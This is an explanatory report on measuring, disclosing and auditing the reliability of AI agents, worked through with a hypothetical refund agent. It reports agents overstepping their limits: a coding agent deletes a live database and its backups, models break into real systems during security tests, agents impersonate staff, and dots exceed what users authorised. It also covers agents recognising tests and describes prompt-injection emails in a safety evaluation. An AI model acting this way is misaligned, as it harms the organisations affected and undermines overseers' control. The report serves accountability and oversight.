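Which errors the shop finds depends on how it looks for them. Customer complaints reveal missing refunds but rarely excessive ones. Matching payments against order records catches duplicates but may miss a refund the agent paid because a customer made up a story. Reading each case against the policy catches more errors but costs much more.

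The shop can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the cases they read. If they find 20 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of 34% to 66%. Dividing the measured rate of 2.5 per 10,000 by those limits gives a corrected rate of 3.8 to 7.4 per 10,000. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from the small number of real errors. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the corrected rate is still too low.

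A shop that can't check every case can check a random sample, but it has to divide by the size of that sample. Six wrong refunds in a sample of 2,400 requests is a rate of 25 per 10,000. Dividing the same six by all 24,000 requests would give 2.5 per 10,000, a tenth of the rate found in the sample.

### Why incident databases can't supply the rate

A buyer might hope to skip this work by looking up a product in a public incident database. The three best-known databases collect cases in different ways.

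The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to include. Its incident numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, and collects no cases of its own.

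Incident counts partly measure what editors and journalists looked at. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, while the whole category for agents and cybersecurity has 11. Atherton, an editor of the database, had noticed reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo and searched the local press for more. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company.

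Entries also differ widely in how much harm they cover. One covers an agent that reportedly tried to delete one person's emails despite commands to stop, while another covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. The OECD's method can also produce duplicates, because it is likely to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event. Its methodology page gives two figures for the monitor's daily output, about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and about 30 in another.

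Most ordinary failures, such as a shop refunding the wrong item, never get into these databases because newspapers don't report them. The OECD acknowledges that its cases are probably only a subset of the incidents that occur. The MIT AI Incident Tracker describes its trends as indicative and notes that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. About half of the reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and these are of little use to someone buying customer-service software.

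Even a complete list of incidents would not give an incident rate, because it would not show how much each product was used. A product with ten incidents in a billion completed tasks is probably safer than one with two in a million, but the databases record only the incidents. Perset and colleagues' reporting form has 29 fields. One records whether deployment was a pilot, narrow, broad or widespread, but none records how much people used the system. Only seven fields are mandatory, and they do not include the product's name or version.

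*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which draws on seven years of editing incident reports, concludes that uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable, so more careful editing would not remove all of it. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use written accounts of incidents to classify causes but not to calculate rates.

Developers should still read the databases to learn what can go wrong. Recent entries include a customer-support bot that reportedly let outsiders take over Instagram accounts, and a trading bot that a user reportedly tricked into transferring $200,000 in digital tokens. Either could give the refund agent's developer an idea for a new kind of incident to define and look for.

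### Crashes and disengagements per mile

Vehicle reporting is more developed because companies record how far their cars drive. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report some crashes within five days of learning about them and report other crashes involving automated driving systems monthly.

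These reports are a good way to find defects, but they don't include the total miles driven, so they give no crash rate. Some companies also confuse automated driving with driver assistance when they categorize their vehicles, and NHTSA has had to work with them on corrections. Marsh, who runs a small company in the field, objects in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2026) that "crash" covers many events that a manufacturer cannot influence, and wants standard categories. Separate categories would help, but removing the disputed crashes altogether would leave each company to argue about which ones were its fault.

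California has collected a different measure, the number of disengagements. A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves autonomous mode, for instance because the safety driver takes over. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
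| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo and seven times the rate. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish this from no change once they allowed for clustering. The rates at Cruise and Pony AI clearly fell, by about 7% and 14% a month respectively.

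Disengagements are a poor measure of danger, even when reported per mile. They leave out hazardous behavior that the driver fails to react to, and a cautious driver who often takes over early can inflate the count. A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to intervene less. Counting the refund agent's hand-overs to staff has the same weakness, so the agent's developer should not present a low hand-over rate as evidence of safety.

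Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now publishes comparisons based on crashes. It reports that in more than 270 million miles up to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have been, or 841 fewer. That implies about 185 injury crashes (0.7 per million miles), compared with about 1,026 (3.8 per million miles) for human drivers. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse.

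This is far better evidence than most sellers of agents offer. Injuries are harder than disengagements to exclude by narrowing a definition, the company gives its mileage, and it files its crashes with a federal regulator. Quartz (2026) adds that the research behind an earlier set of figures had passed peer review, but that analysts noted the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results therefore don't show how the cars would do on an unmapped country road. They also provide little evidence about deaths. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even 270 million miles would include only about three at that rate, too few for a precise comparison.

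### What a useful incident report contains

To prevent another incident, developers need a detailed account of the previous one, which a rate doesn't provide. Two cases from 2026 show how much such accounts can vary.

In April the programming agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, and all its backups. The agent had misinterpreted a routine task, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS's customers lost reservations and records.

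That summary, which a language model wrote, gives the product, the model, the harm and the length of the outage. It leaves out most of what another company would need to avoid the same accident, such as why the agent had permission to delete backups and whether anyone had to approve the command. It also doesn't include how many similar tasks the agent had completed safely, so readers can't tell from it how often Cursor deletes databases.

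In the second case, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests should have been cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. OpenAI had disclosed a similar event nine days earlier, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

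According to the report, the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The incidents had therefore gone undetected by both the developer and the affected organisations for up to about three months. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, the damage was obvious almost at once.

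It also reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic also withdrew its original description of the incidents as closer to operational failures, concluding that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

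The two searches show how easily the choice of denominator can make a rate misleading. Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000, while seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times smaller, mainly because the wider search included a huge number of records from work that was unlikely to lead to such an incident. Neither figure is an incident rate for customers, because the incidents happened during attack exercises with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

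Sometimes the affected organisation reports the incident itself. During a safety-testing firm's evaluation in late October, agents attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI published an account but did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved. A victim can describe the harm well, but usually only the developer or tester can supply the version, permissions and number of runs.

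For the refund agent, a report should give the version, the task, the agent's permissions, any approval step, the harm, and the dates the incident began, was discovered and ended. It should also state how many cases the developer checked for similar errors. It should date its explanation of the cause, since the first explanation may be wrong.

### Legal duties to report

AI law requires companies to tell regulators about only a few of the failures that matter to an ordinary buyer. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted reporting duties, but these set high thresholds or cover only a narrow group of companies.

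| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days at most, with shorter limits for deaths and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; in 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, for most systems to December 2027 at the latest |
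| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and credit scoring, but would not normally include a refund agent.

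California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold. It covers deaths and injuries that result from loss of control over a model, or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. New York's amended law largely follows California's approach.

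TIME likewise notes that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the thresholds in the EU Act and SB 53. Consider how these laws would treat some more ordinary failures:

- The refund agent pays 2,000 wrong refunds in one night, at a cost of £120,000. Nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion, so SB 53 would not apply even if the developer had trained a model large enough to be covered.
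- A programming agent deletes a company's database, as happened to PocketOS. This also falls short of California's threshold. In the EU it might count as serious harm to property, but programming agents are not generally high-risk systems, so any duty would probably fall on the developer of the underlying model.
- A support agent shows one customer another's address. The AI laws would rarely require a report. EU data protection law may require the shop to notify a regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

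Nobody appears to have been injured in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, so even those may not have met California's definition. Yet the FTC has since opened an investigation into risks from the same companies' products. Most of these duties also fall on the company that trained the model, so if the refund agent's developer builds on someone else's model, it may have no duty to tell anyone about an error in its own scaffold.

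### Whether published rates punish the companies that look hardest

Developers can fairly object that publishing incident rates makes a company that searches carefully look worse than one that doesn't. Suppose two refund agents each make 12 wrong payments in 24,000 requests. One developer finds 11 and publishes a rate of 4.6 per 10,000, while the other finds two and publishes 0.8. A shop that compares the published rates will choose the second agent, and the first developer will have a reason to stop looking. Anthropic's experience makes this worry more realistic, because the organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, and without a search it would have had nothing to disclose.

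One reply is to keep reports confidential, as aviation does with near misses. US pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for agents could collect cases like the refund agent's 60 blocked payments, which developers have little reason to publicise.

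Confidential reports don't give buyers an incident rate, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to file them. A rise may mean more danger or more trust in the scheme. Wei and Heim list the policy goal as the first of seven dimensions in designing a reporting system. Here the goals conflict, because developers will share mistakes more freely in private, but buyers can use only public reports. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour a mixed system with mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. A mixed system seems right for agents too, with confidential reports for near misses and public reports for serious harm.

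It would be better to publish the detection rate next to the incident rate. Suppose planted errors show that the first developer's reviewers catch about 92% of wrong payments and the second's catch 17%. Dividing each published rate by its detection rate gives about 5 per 10,000 for both, so the first developer is not penalized for checking more carefully. Someone other than the developer would have to plant the errors and audit the logs, because a developer could otherwise plant only obvious errors and report a misleadingly high detection rate.

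## Writing the disclosure and keeping it current

The refund agent's developer now has success rates for each type of request, an intervention rate and an incident rate. A shop owner needs the main figures on a page readable in a few minutes, while a specialist checking them needs the protocol and the results of individual runs. Few AI companies publish anything that suits both readers, partly because most of their documentation is based on a format meant for simpler products.

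### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that format, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted people choosing between models to compare them on fairness to different groups as well as on ordinary test scores. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists the card's nine sections, which include the model's version, how its makers measured performance, the training and testing data, and ethical considerations. The original examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Each takes one input and returns one answer, so Mitchell and colleagues had no reason to include payment limits or staff approvals.

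Many developers adopted model cards, but *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that developers often left out the sections on evaluation and limitations. It also found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, so developers could benefit from writing one even if they left those sections empty.

System cards came later and cover the safeguards and other software around a model. *Policy Cards* (2025) criticises both formats as largely descriptive, because they report how a company trained or tested a system without setting rules that the system must obey in use. The paper proposes a machine-readable file of such rules, which for the refund agent could include the limit of £200 per order. If the software enforces the limit, the shop can check it in the settings instead of trusting a sentence on a website.

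### OpenAI's card for dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working in the background after the user has left. Each one works on its own cloud computer with a web browser, and users can link it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). In *Introducing dots*, OpenAI advertises them as "built to handle everything". On launch day, it also added an appendix on dots to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model that powers them.

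| Question | What the appendix gives | What a buyer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How OpenAI built its safety tests, with the number of runs for several of them | The share of ordinary tasks that dots complete |
| Baseline | The same model in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | A comparison with people, or with the buyer's present software |
| Autonomy | A policy on when dots must ask the user, and tests with different time budgets | How often dots ask, and how often users step in |
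| Incidents | Failure rates in simulations | Harmful events per stated amount of real use |

The safety tests are described in enough detail for outsiders to judge some of them. In one, OpenAI gave dots 100 simulated inboxes, each with 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks that tried to make the agent leak data or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If every email were an independent test, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 1.8 successes per 10,000 attacks. But emails in the same inbox are hardly independent, and treating each inbox as one test rules out only a success rate above about 3% of inboxes.

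Another test changed the task or withdrew a permission while dots were working. The dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 98%).

The most worrying result is that dots exceeded what the user had authorised more often in longer sequences of work. OpenAI gave them an opening task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task. It found no severe violations, but moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between to 19.7% with ten. An agent that never switches off will handle far more than twelve tasks, and the test doesn't show whether the rate keeps rising.

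On launch day, OpenAI could have reported how often its employees' dots completed their work, though it could not yet have measured incidents among customers. Its employees already had dots, and it had replayed 5,000 of their requests to test an automatic reviewer.

OpenAI's older *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before 100% of financial transactions. The dots appendix has no equivalent figure, although the confirmation rate would be one of the first things to ask about an agent that can spend money.

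### Why a model's card cannot stand in for a product's

A model's card usually describes a different configuration from the one customers buy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. In those tests, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is useful to a developer choosing a model, but a finished product may do much better with the safeguards on, or worse if its developer has given it careless instructions or too much access.

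One product can also run on several models. The AI Agent Index recorded that Codex used GPT-5 by default but let some users switch to older models, whose results could differ.

OpenAI found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour when the same model ran in dots (0.84%) and in Codex, so the software around the model made little difference in this comparison. OpenAI had written a separate confirmation policy for dots, so it was comparing two whole products and could only learn that they were similar by testing both.

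Even a card written for the product may omit the advertised figure. Amazon's Nova Act is an agent that fills in forms and makes bookings in a web browser. In *Building AI agents that actually work*, Amazon advertises "customers achieving 90% reliability" with it. The product's card, AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, lists three criteria for success: the agent completes the task as instructed, makes no error that needs manual repair, and meets standards of safety, fairness and reliability. The card describes scores as averages of "typically 5" runs but gives no task success rate, so a buyer can't tell which customers achieved 90%, on what tasks, or whether they used those criteria.

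AWS tells customers to test their own workflows because websites and instructions vary so much. That is good advice, but Amazon should still explain a figure it chose to advertise.

### Agent cards without evidence

In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners asked for an "agent card" that would work like a nutrition label. It would list an agent's tools and autonomy level, and give evidence that the agent has no more access than it needs. A shop would find this helpful, but the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) already uses the name "agent card" for a file that contains no evidence.

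A2A is an open standard that lets one agent find another and hand it work. Google proposed it in 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. An agent's operator publishes a card describing it at a fixed web address. The card has 14 fields, and the eight required ones include a name, a description, a version and a list of skills. None of the 14 fields is for a success rate, a test date or an incident count.

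A language model may read the description to decide which agent gets a job, so an exaggerated claim could win the job without any person seeing it. Developers can sign the card, which proves who published it and that nobody has changed it since. But as *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out, a signature does not make the claims true. The refund agent's developer could enter "resolves 90% of requests autonomously" as the description and sign the card. It would be better to use the card's optional documentation link to point to the full disclosure.

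### Whether voluntary documentation is improving

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) attributes new disclosures in 2024 partly to the index's own process, in which 14 companies prepared transparency reports on request.

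The average then fell 18 points to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. The researchers updated their criteria for the first time that year, and the set of companies also changed, so the fall in the average probably overstates the decline. Still, the scores don't support the idea that voluntary documentation steadily improves.

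The differences between companies are easier to interpret because all 13 faced the same criteria. The companies fell into three clusters, with average scores of about 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford, 2025). Since some companies can score about 75, the others can't plausibly claim that such disclosure is impossible.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling to businesses are considerably more transparent than the rest. The gap is widest for disclosures about the data, labour and computing used to build a model, which would tell a shop owner little about wrong refunds.

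### What experiments on short labels found

Experiments on privacy policies and medicines suggest that short labels can work but that readers rarely look beyond them. In a 2009 study of 749 internet users, McDonald and colleagues compared ordinary privacy policies with two standardised formats, including a layered policy that put a short summary before the full text. People answered questions faster with the layered policy but less accurately. No format let them understand the companies' practices reliably.

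A year later, Kelley and colleagues tested a standardised table modelled on nutrition labels with 764 participants. People found information in it faster and more accurately than in ordinary privacy policies. Agent disclosures should likewise use the same rows in the same order for every product, which no developer can arrange alone.

The closest evidence on disclosures that consist mostly of numbers, like the refund agent's, comes from medicine. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) replaced the fine print in drug advertisements with a table showing how many people each drug helped and how many had side effects. Among people who saw the table, 68% said they would take the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the fine print.

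None of these experiments involved AI agents or business buyers, so a developer should ask a dozen shop owners to read its draft and work out how many of their own requests would still need staff. If most get it wrong, the developer should rewrite the draft, even if it is accurate.

### Three layers, and who supplies them

The first layer is a line beside the advertised claim, in type of similar size. Because many readers will stop there, it must include any limitation that would change their minds, such as approvals by remote reviewers.

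A one-page summary for prospective buyers comes next. It gives the results for each type of request, the people involved, the known errors and anything the developer hasn't measured.

The technical file gives evaluators the protocol, the results of every run, the grading rules, the audit method and the exact configuration. Parts of it may have to stay private because they could contain customers' messages or help fraudsters. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends generating a system card automatically whenever a company builds a new version, with one edition for the public and a fuller one for internal use. If both editions come from the same records, the public figures are less likely to differ from the internal ones.

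No single company has all this information.

| Company | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | The exact model version, its known weaknesses and advance notice of changes |
| Developer of the refund agent | The scaffold, the simulated test, the remote reviewers' records and faults found at other shops |
| The shop, as deployer | The mix of requests, the refund policy, staff corrections, returning customers and any limits it has changed |

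The contract should require each company to pass on its part and allow the developer to publish the shop's percentages without naming the shop. The refund agent's developer makes the claim, so it should be responsible for the whole page, including any wrong figures a customer supplied.

### The refund agent's disclosure

The page below uses the invented figures from the simulated test and the shop's records. The version number, the dates and the details about the reviewers are also invented.

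| Refund agent, version 1.0 | Published 1 July |
|---|---|
| What it does | Decides refund requests under the shop's written policy and pays up to £200 per order, only to the original payment card |
| Where the figures come from | One shop: 10,000 requests received in March for success rates; 24,000 requests attempted from March to May for errors. We did not change the agent in that time |
| Meaning of "resolved" | The shop's staff did no work on the request, and the customer did not return with the same problem within 30 days |
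| All requests | 45% resolved with no person involved; 15% resolved after our reviewers approved the payment; 40% left to the shop's staff, including 20% that the agent never attempted |
| Damaged goods | Of 5,000 attempts: 78% resolved with no person, 6% after approval, 16% left to staff |
| Late returns | Of 3,000 attempts: 20% resolved with no person, 40% after approval, 40% left to staff |
| People involved | Our reviewers work in Ireland and see the customer's name, messages and order. Nobody watches the other cases live |
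| Comparison with staff | With our reviewers' help, the agent resolved 75% of the requests it attempted. The shop's experienced staff resolve 78% of such requests |
| Wrong refunds | Six found, or 2.5 per 10,000 attempts (95% interval 0.9–5.4), worth £450 out of £900,000 paid. Our checks caught 20 of 40 planted errors, so the true rate is probably about 5 per 10,000. Safeguards blocked another 60 wrong payments |
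| Exposed customer data | None found. This rules out only rates above about 1.25 per 10,000 attempts, or higher ones if our checks missed any |
| Simulated test | 90% of 800 runs succeeded (95% interval 87–93%; 200 past requests, four runs each). The agent succeeded in all four runs on 80% of requests |
| Not measured | Results at other shops; wrongly refused refunds; reworded requests; payment time-outs; the share of payments our reviewers reject; how much costs vary |
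| Updates | After any major change, and by 1 October at the latest. Old versions, corrections and the protocol are on the linked page |

The row listing what the developer hasn't measured may be the hardest to get a marketing department to approve. It keeps readers from assuming that the agent does well on anything the disclosure leaves out. Wrongly refused refunds are the most serious thing left unmeasured, because an agent could keep wrong payments rare simply by refusing refunds.

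The advertised claim, "resolves 90% of requests autonomously", has to be replaced with one that these figures support, such as "Resolved 45% of one shop's refund requests with no person involved." The line beside it could read, "Our reviewers approved another 15%, and the shop's staff handled the other 40%. Your results will depend on the requests you receive."

The developer could truthfully advertise 90% "in a simulated shop", but many buyers would remember only the number. If the developer did so after seeing the shop's records, it would also resemble Workado, which advertised a much higher accuracy than testing found. The 90% belongs on the one-page summary, where buyers can compare it with the 75% of attempts the agent resolved in real use.

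The developer will lose sales by halving the headline figure if rivals keep advertising simulated results. But a customer's records are then unlikely to contradict the figure, although a shop with many late returns will still get worse results than advertised.

### When the old figures stop being valid

Different changes affect different figures, so the developer should decide in advance what each kind of change requires.

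| Change | Consequence for the disclosure |
|---|---|
| A new model, or an update to the present one | Withdraw every performance figure as a description of the current version and rerun the protocol |
| New instructions, tools, memory or retry rules | Retest whatever the change could affect; rerun everything if that is unclear |
| A payment limit of £2,000 instead of £200 | Withdraw the error figures and repeat the audit, since larger refunds may attract more fraud |
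| Fewer reviewers, or a different rule on which payments they see | Measure the 45% and 15% again, along with wrong refunds |
| A different mix of requests | Keep the rates for each type and recalculate the totals |

A change in the mix of requests can matter as much as a new model. Suppose the shop still receives 10,000 requests, but the agent's 8,000 attempts are now 3,000 for damaged goods and 5,000 for late returns. At the published rates, it would resolve 2,340 of the damaged-goods requests and 1,000 of the late returns without a person. The headline figure would fall from 45% to 33% with no change to the software.

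The developer may not control when its model changes, so it should fix the model version where the supplier allows this and require notice of changes where it doesn't. AWS promises to notify customers of new Nova Act versions and give them time to migrate. It also advises them to test each version before using it for real work. A shop should want the same notice and time to migrate from the refund agent's developer.

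A developer can automatically generate a new page with the version, permissions and simulated results the day the product changes, but the page can't include a new rate that depends on waiting 30 days for customers to come back. Until the new version has its own records, both the page and the advertisement should label the live figures "from version 1.0". If the developer releases new versions faster than it can collect live results, it should advertise only the dated result of a named version.

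### Archives and corrections

Each version of the disclosure should have its own permanent web address, with a notice at the top that links to its replacement. The developer should keep each version available for as long as any customer uses the product version it describes, and afterwards for as long as a customer could bring a claim over it.

Outsiders can keep copies too. ConductAtlas (2026) stores dated versions of AI companies' documents with a digital fingerprint of each. In August it detected a change to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5, but only links to news articles had changed. Someone still has to read both versions to find out whether a change matters.

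The change log on the GPT-6 Astra card is a good start. On 22 September, OpenAI recorded that it had corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because the earlier tests were misconfigured. But the entry doesn't give the old and new values, so readers can't tell from it whether the mistake was trivial. The refund agent's log should give both values, the cause and the date of discovery.

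Customers may miss a correction in the log, since a shop that bought the agent in July has little reason to reread the sales page in November, so the developer should keep a named contact at every customer and write to them directly. If it found six more wrong refunds from the spring, for example, it could write: "We reported 2.5 wrong refunds per 10,000 attempts. The correct figure is 5, before allowing for errors our checks missed. Please recheck refunds paid from March to May." The developer should also correct the advertisement the same day and tell any company that resells the agent.

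Developers should report urgent faults without waiting to correct the page. If the agent starts paying the wrong people, the developer should warn shops at once and tell them how to switch off payments, then publish the new rate when it has one.

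## Checking that a disclosure is true

The company that sells the refund agent also writes its disclosure, and a shop owner can't easily tell a true disclosure from a well-written false one. Suppose a less honest developer sold the same agent, left its remote reviewers out of the disclosure and claimed that the agent "resolves 60% of requests autonomously". The arithmetic would be correct, but reviewers would have approved a quarter of the resolved cases. An outside checker could test the claim in six ways, listed roughly from least to most demanding.

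| Check | Access needed | What it catches | What it misses | Would it reveal the reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the protocol against the page | Both documents | Changed definitions, missing results | Anything false in both documents | It could raise the suspicion |
| Recompute the figures | One record per request | Wrong sums, denominators and intervals | Invented or missing records | Only if the records include approvals or payment times |
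| Rerun the test | The tested version and the simulated shop | Lucky or invented scores | Tuning to the known tasks | No |
| Run hidden tasks | The product, plus tasks the developer has never seen | Tuning and leaked answers | Differences between the test and live use | No |
| Sample live logs | The developer's and the shop's logs | Human work, reopened cases, wrong refunds | Events that nobody logged | Yes, if the logs are complete |
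| Buy anonymously | Money and an ordinary account | Differences between the product tested and the product sold | Rare errors | Probably, from delays |

Reading the documents takes only a few hours and can reveal many discrepancies. The refund agent's protocol covers the first 1,000 requests at five shops, while its page reports on 10,000 requests at one shop. Unless the developer filed an amendment, a checker should ask what happened at the other four. The protocol also requires that "no employee" worked on a resolved case, but the page rules out work only by "the shop's staff". Presto Automation made the same change to its wording when outside workers were entering its restaurant orders.

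Careful readers will mostly agree on what a document contains. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues had to settle discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 entries, but this agreement doesn't show that what the companies published was true.

Raw records may contain clues that the developer overlooked. If some payments were sent 20 minutes after the agent's decision, and never when it was night in Ireland, a checker would suspect that a person was approving them.

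Rerunning the simulated test on the same 200 requests should give a score within about two points of 90%, because only the 40 unsteady requests can turn out differently. With 200 new requests, the score can vary more by chance, so only a score below about 86% would be good evidence that the published figure was too high. Both tests could confirm the 90% without revealing the reviewers, who work only on live payments.

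Live logs are the best place to look for hidden human work. Reviewers approved 1,500 of the 6,000 resolved cases, so a random sample of 20 has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of including at least one approved case. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of cases that reviewers approved to within about four percentage points. The checker has to draw the sample, and needs the developer's payment logs as well as the shop's because the shop's might show only that the money went out. The checker should also compare the logs with the bank's payment times, since a dishonest developer could delete the approval records before the check.

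Without needing anyone's permission, the checker could buy goods from the shop anonymously, return them and time the refunds, but would have to choose the cases well. Reviewers approve 40% of late returns and 6% of requests about damaged goods. Ten late returns would therefore almost certainly include at least one that went through a reviewer, but ten requests about damaged goods would have a less than even chance of including one. The goods and the complaints would also have to be genuine, because asking for a refund on a false pretext could be fraud.

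### Products tuned to a known test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a product can be designed to defeat a known test. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

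Regulators could have rerun the official test any number of times and got the same clean result. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they uncovered the software only after independent analysis. Researchers at West Virginia University had measured the cars' emissions on the road. The EPA issued its first violation notice in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would screen for such devices.

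A gap between test results and ordinary use does not prove cheating. In July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the diesel emissions claims against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën (Vimal, 2026, *Carmakers win bulk of first UK High Court diesel emissions ruling*).

Official figures can also become inaccurate without any secret software. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares European cars' official carbon dioxide emissions with their emissions on the road. Under the old laboratory test, real emissions were 4% above the official value for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% above it for those registered in 2016. Driving habits alone could hardly explain such a large change, so carmakers had probably learned to tailor their cars to the test. A new test, introduced from 2017, is much closer to real driving, but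 the gap is growing again. Meters in the cars showed a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023.

The new test is far less accurate for plug-in hybrids because it relies on an assumption about how people use them. The campaign group T&E (2025) reports that the official figures were based on 84% electric driving, while the meters recorded 27%. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value. A simulated test of the refund agent could be inaccurate for the same reason if it included too few late returns.

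An AI agent may behave differently in a test even if nobody programmed it to. PPC Land (2026), reporting on a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley, notes that models can recognise tests. The refund agent might notice that simulated customers never make typing errors. Hidden tasks therefore have to look like real requests, and the safest way to do this is to mix them in with real requests at a shop that has agreed to it.

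The fuel meters in new EU cars are a good model for agent products. Since 2021, new cars have had to record their fuel use and distance, and the European Environment Agency says the latest dataset covers 9.9 million vehicles. The European Commission uses the data to check whether the laboratory test still represents real driving. Agent products could carry a standard counter of approvals, hand-overs and returning customers. Carmakers have to show that their meters are accurate, and someone would have to check the agents' counters too.

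### Who pays the checker

A checker who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason not to look too closely. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this, from a two-year randomised experiment on pollution audits run with the state regulator in Gujarat, India.

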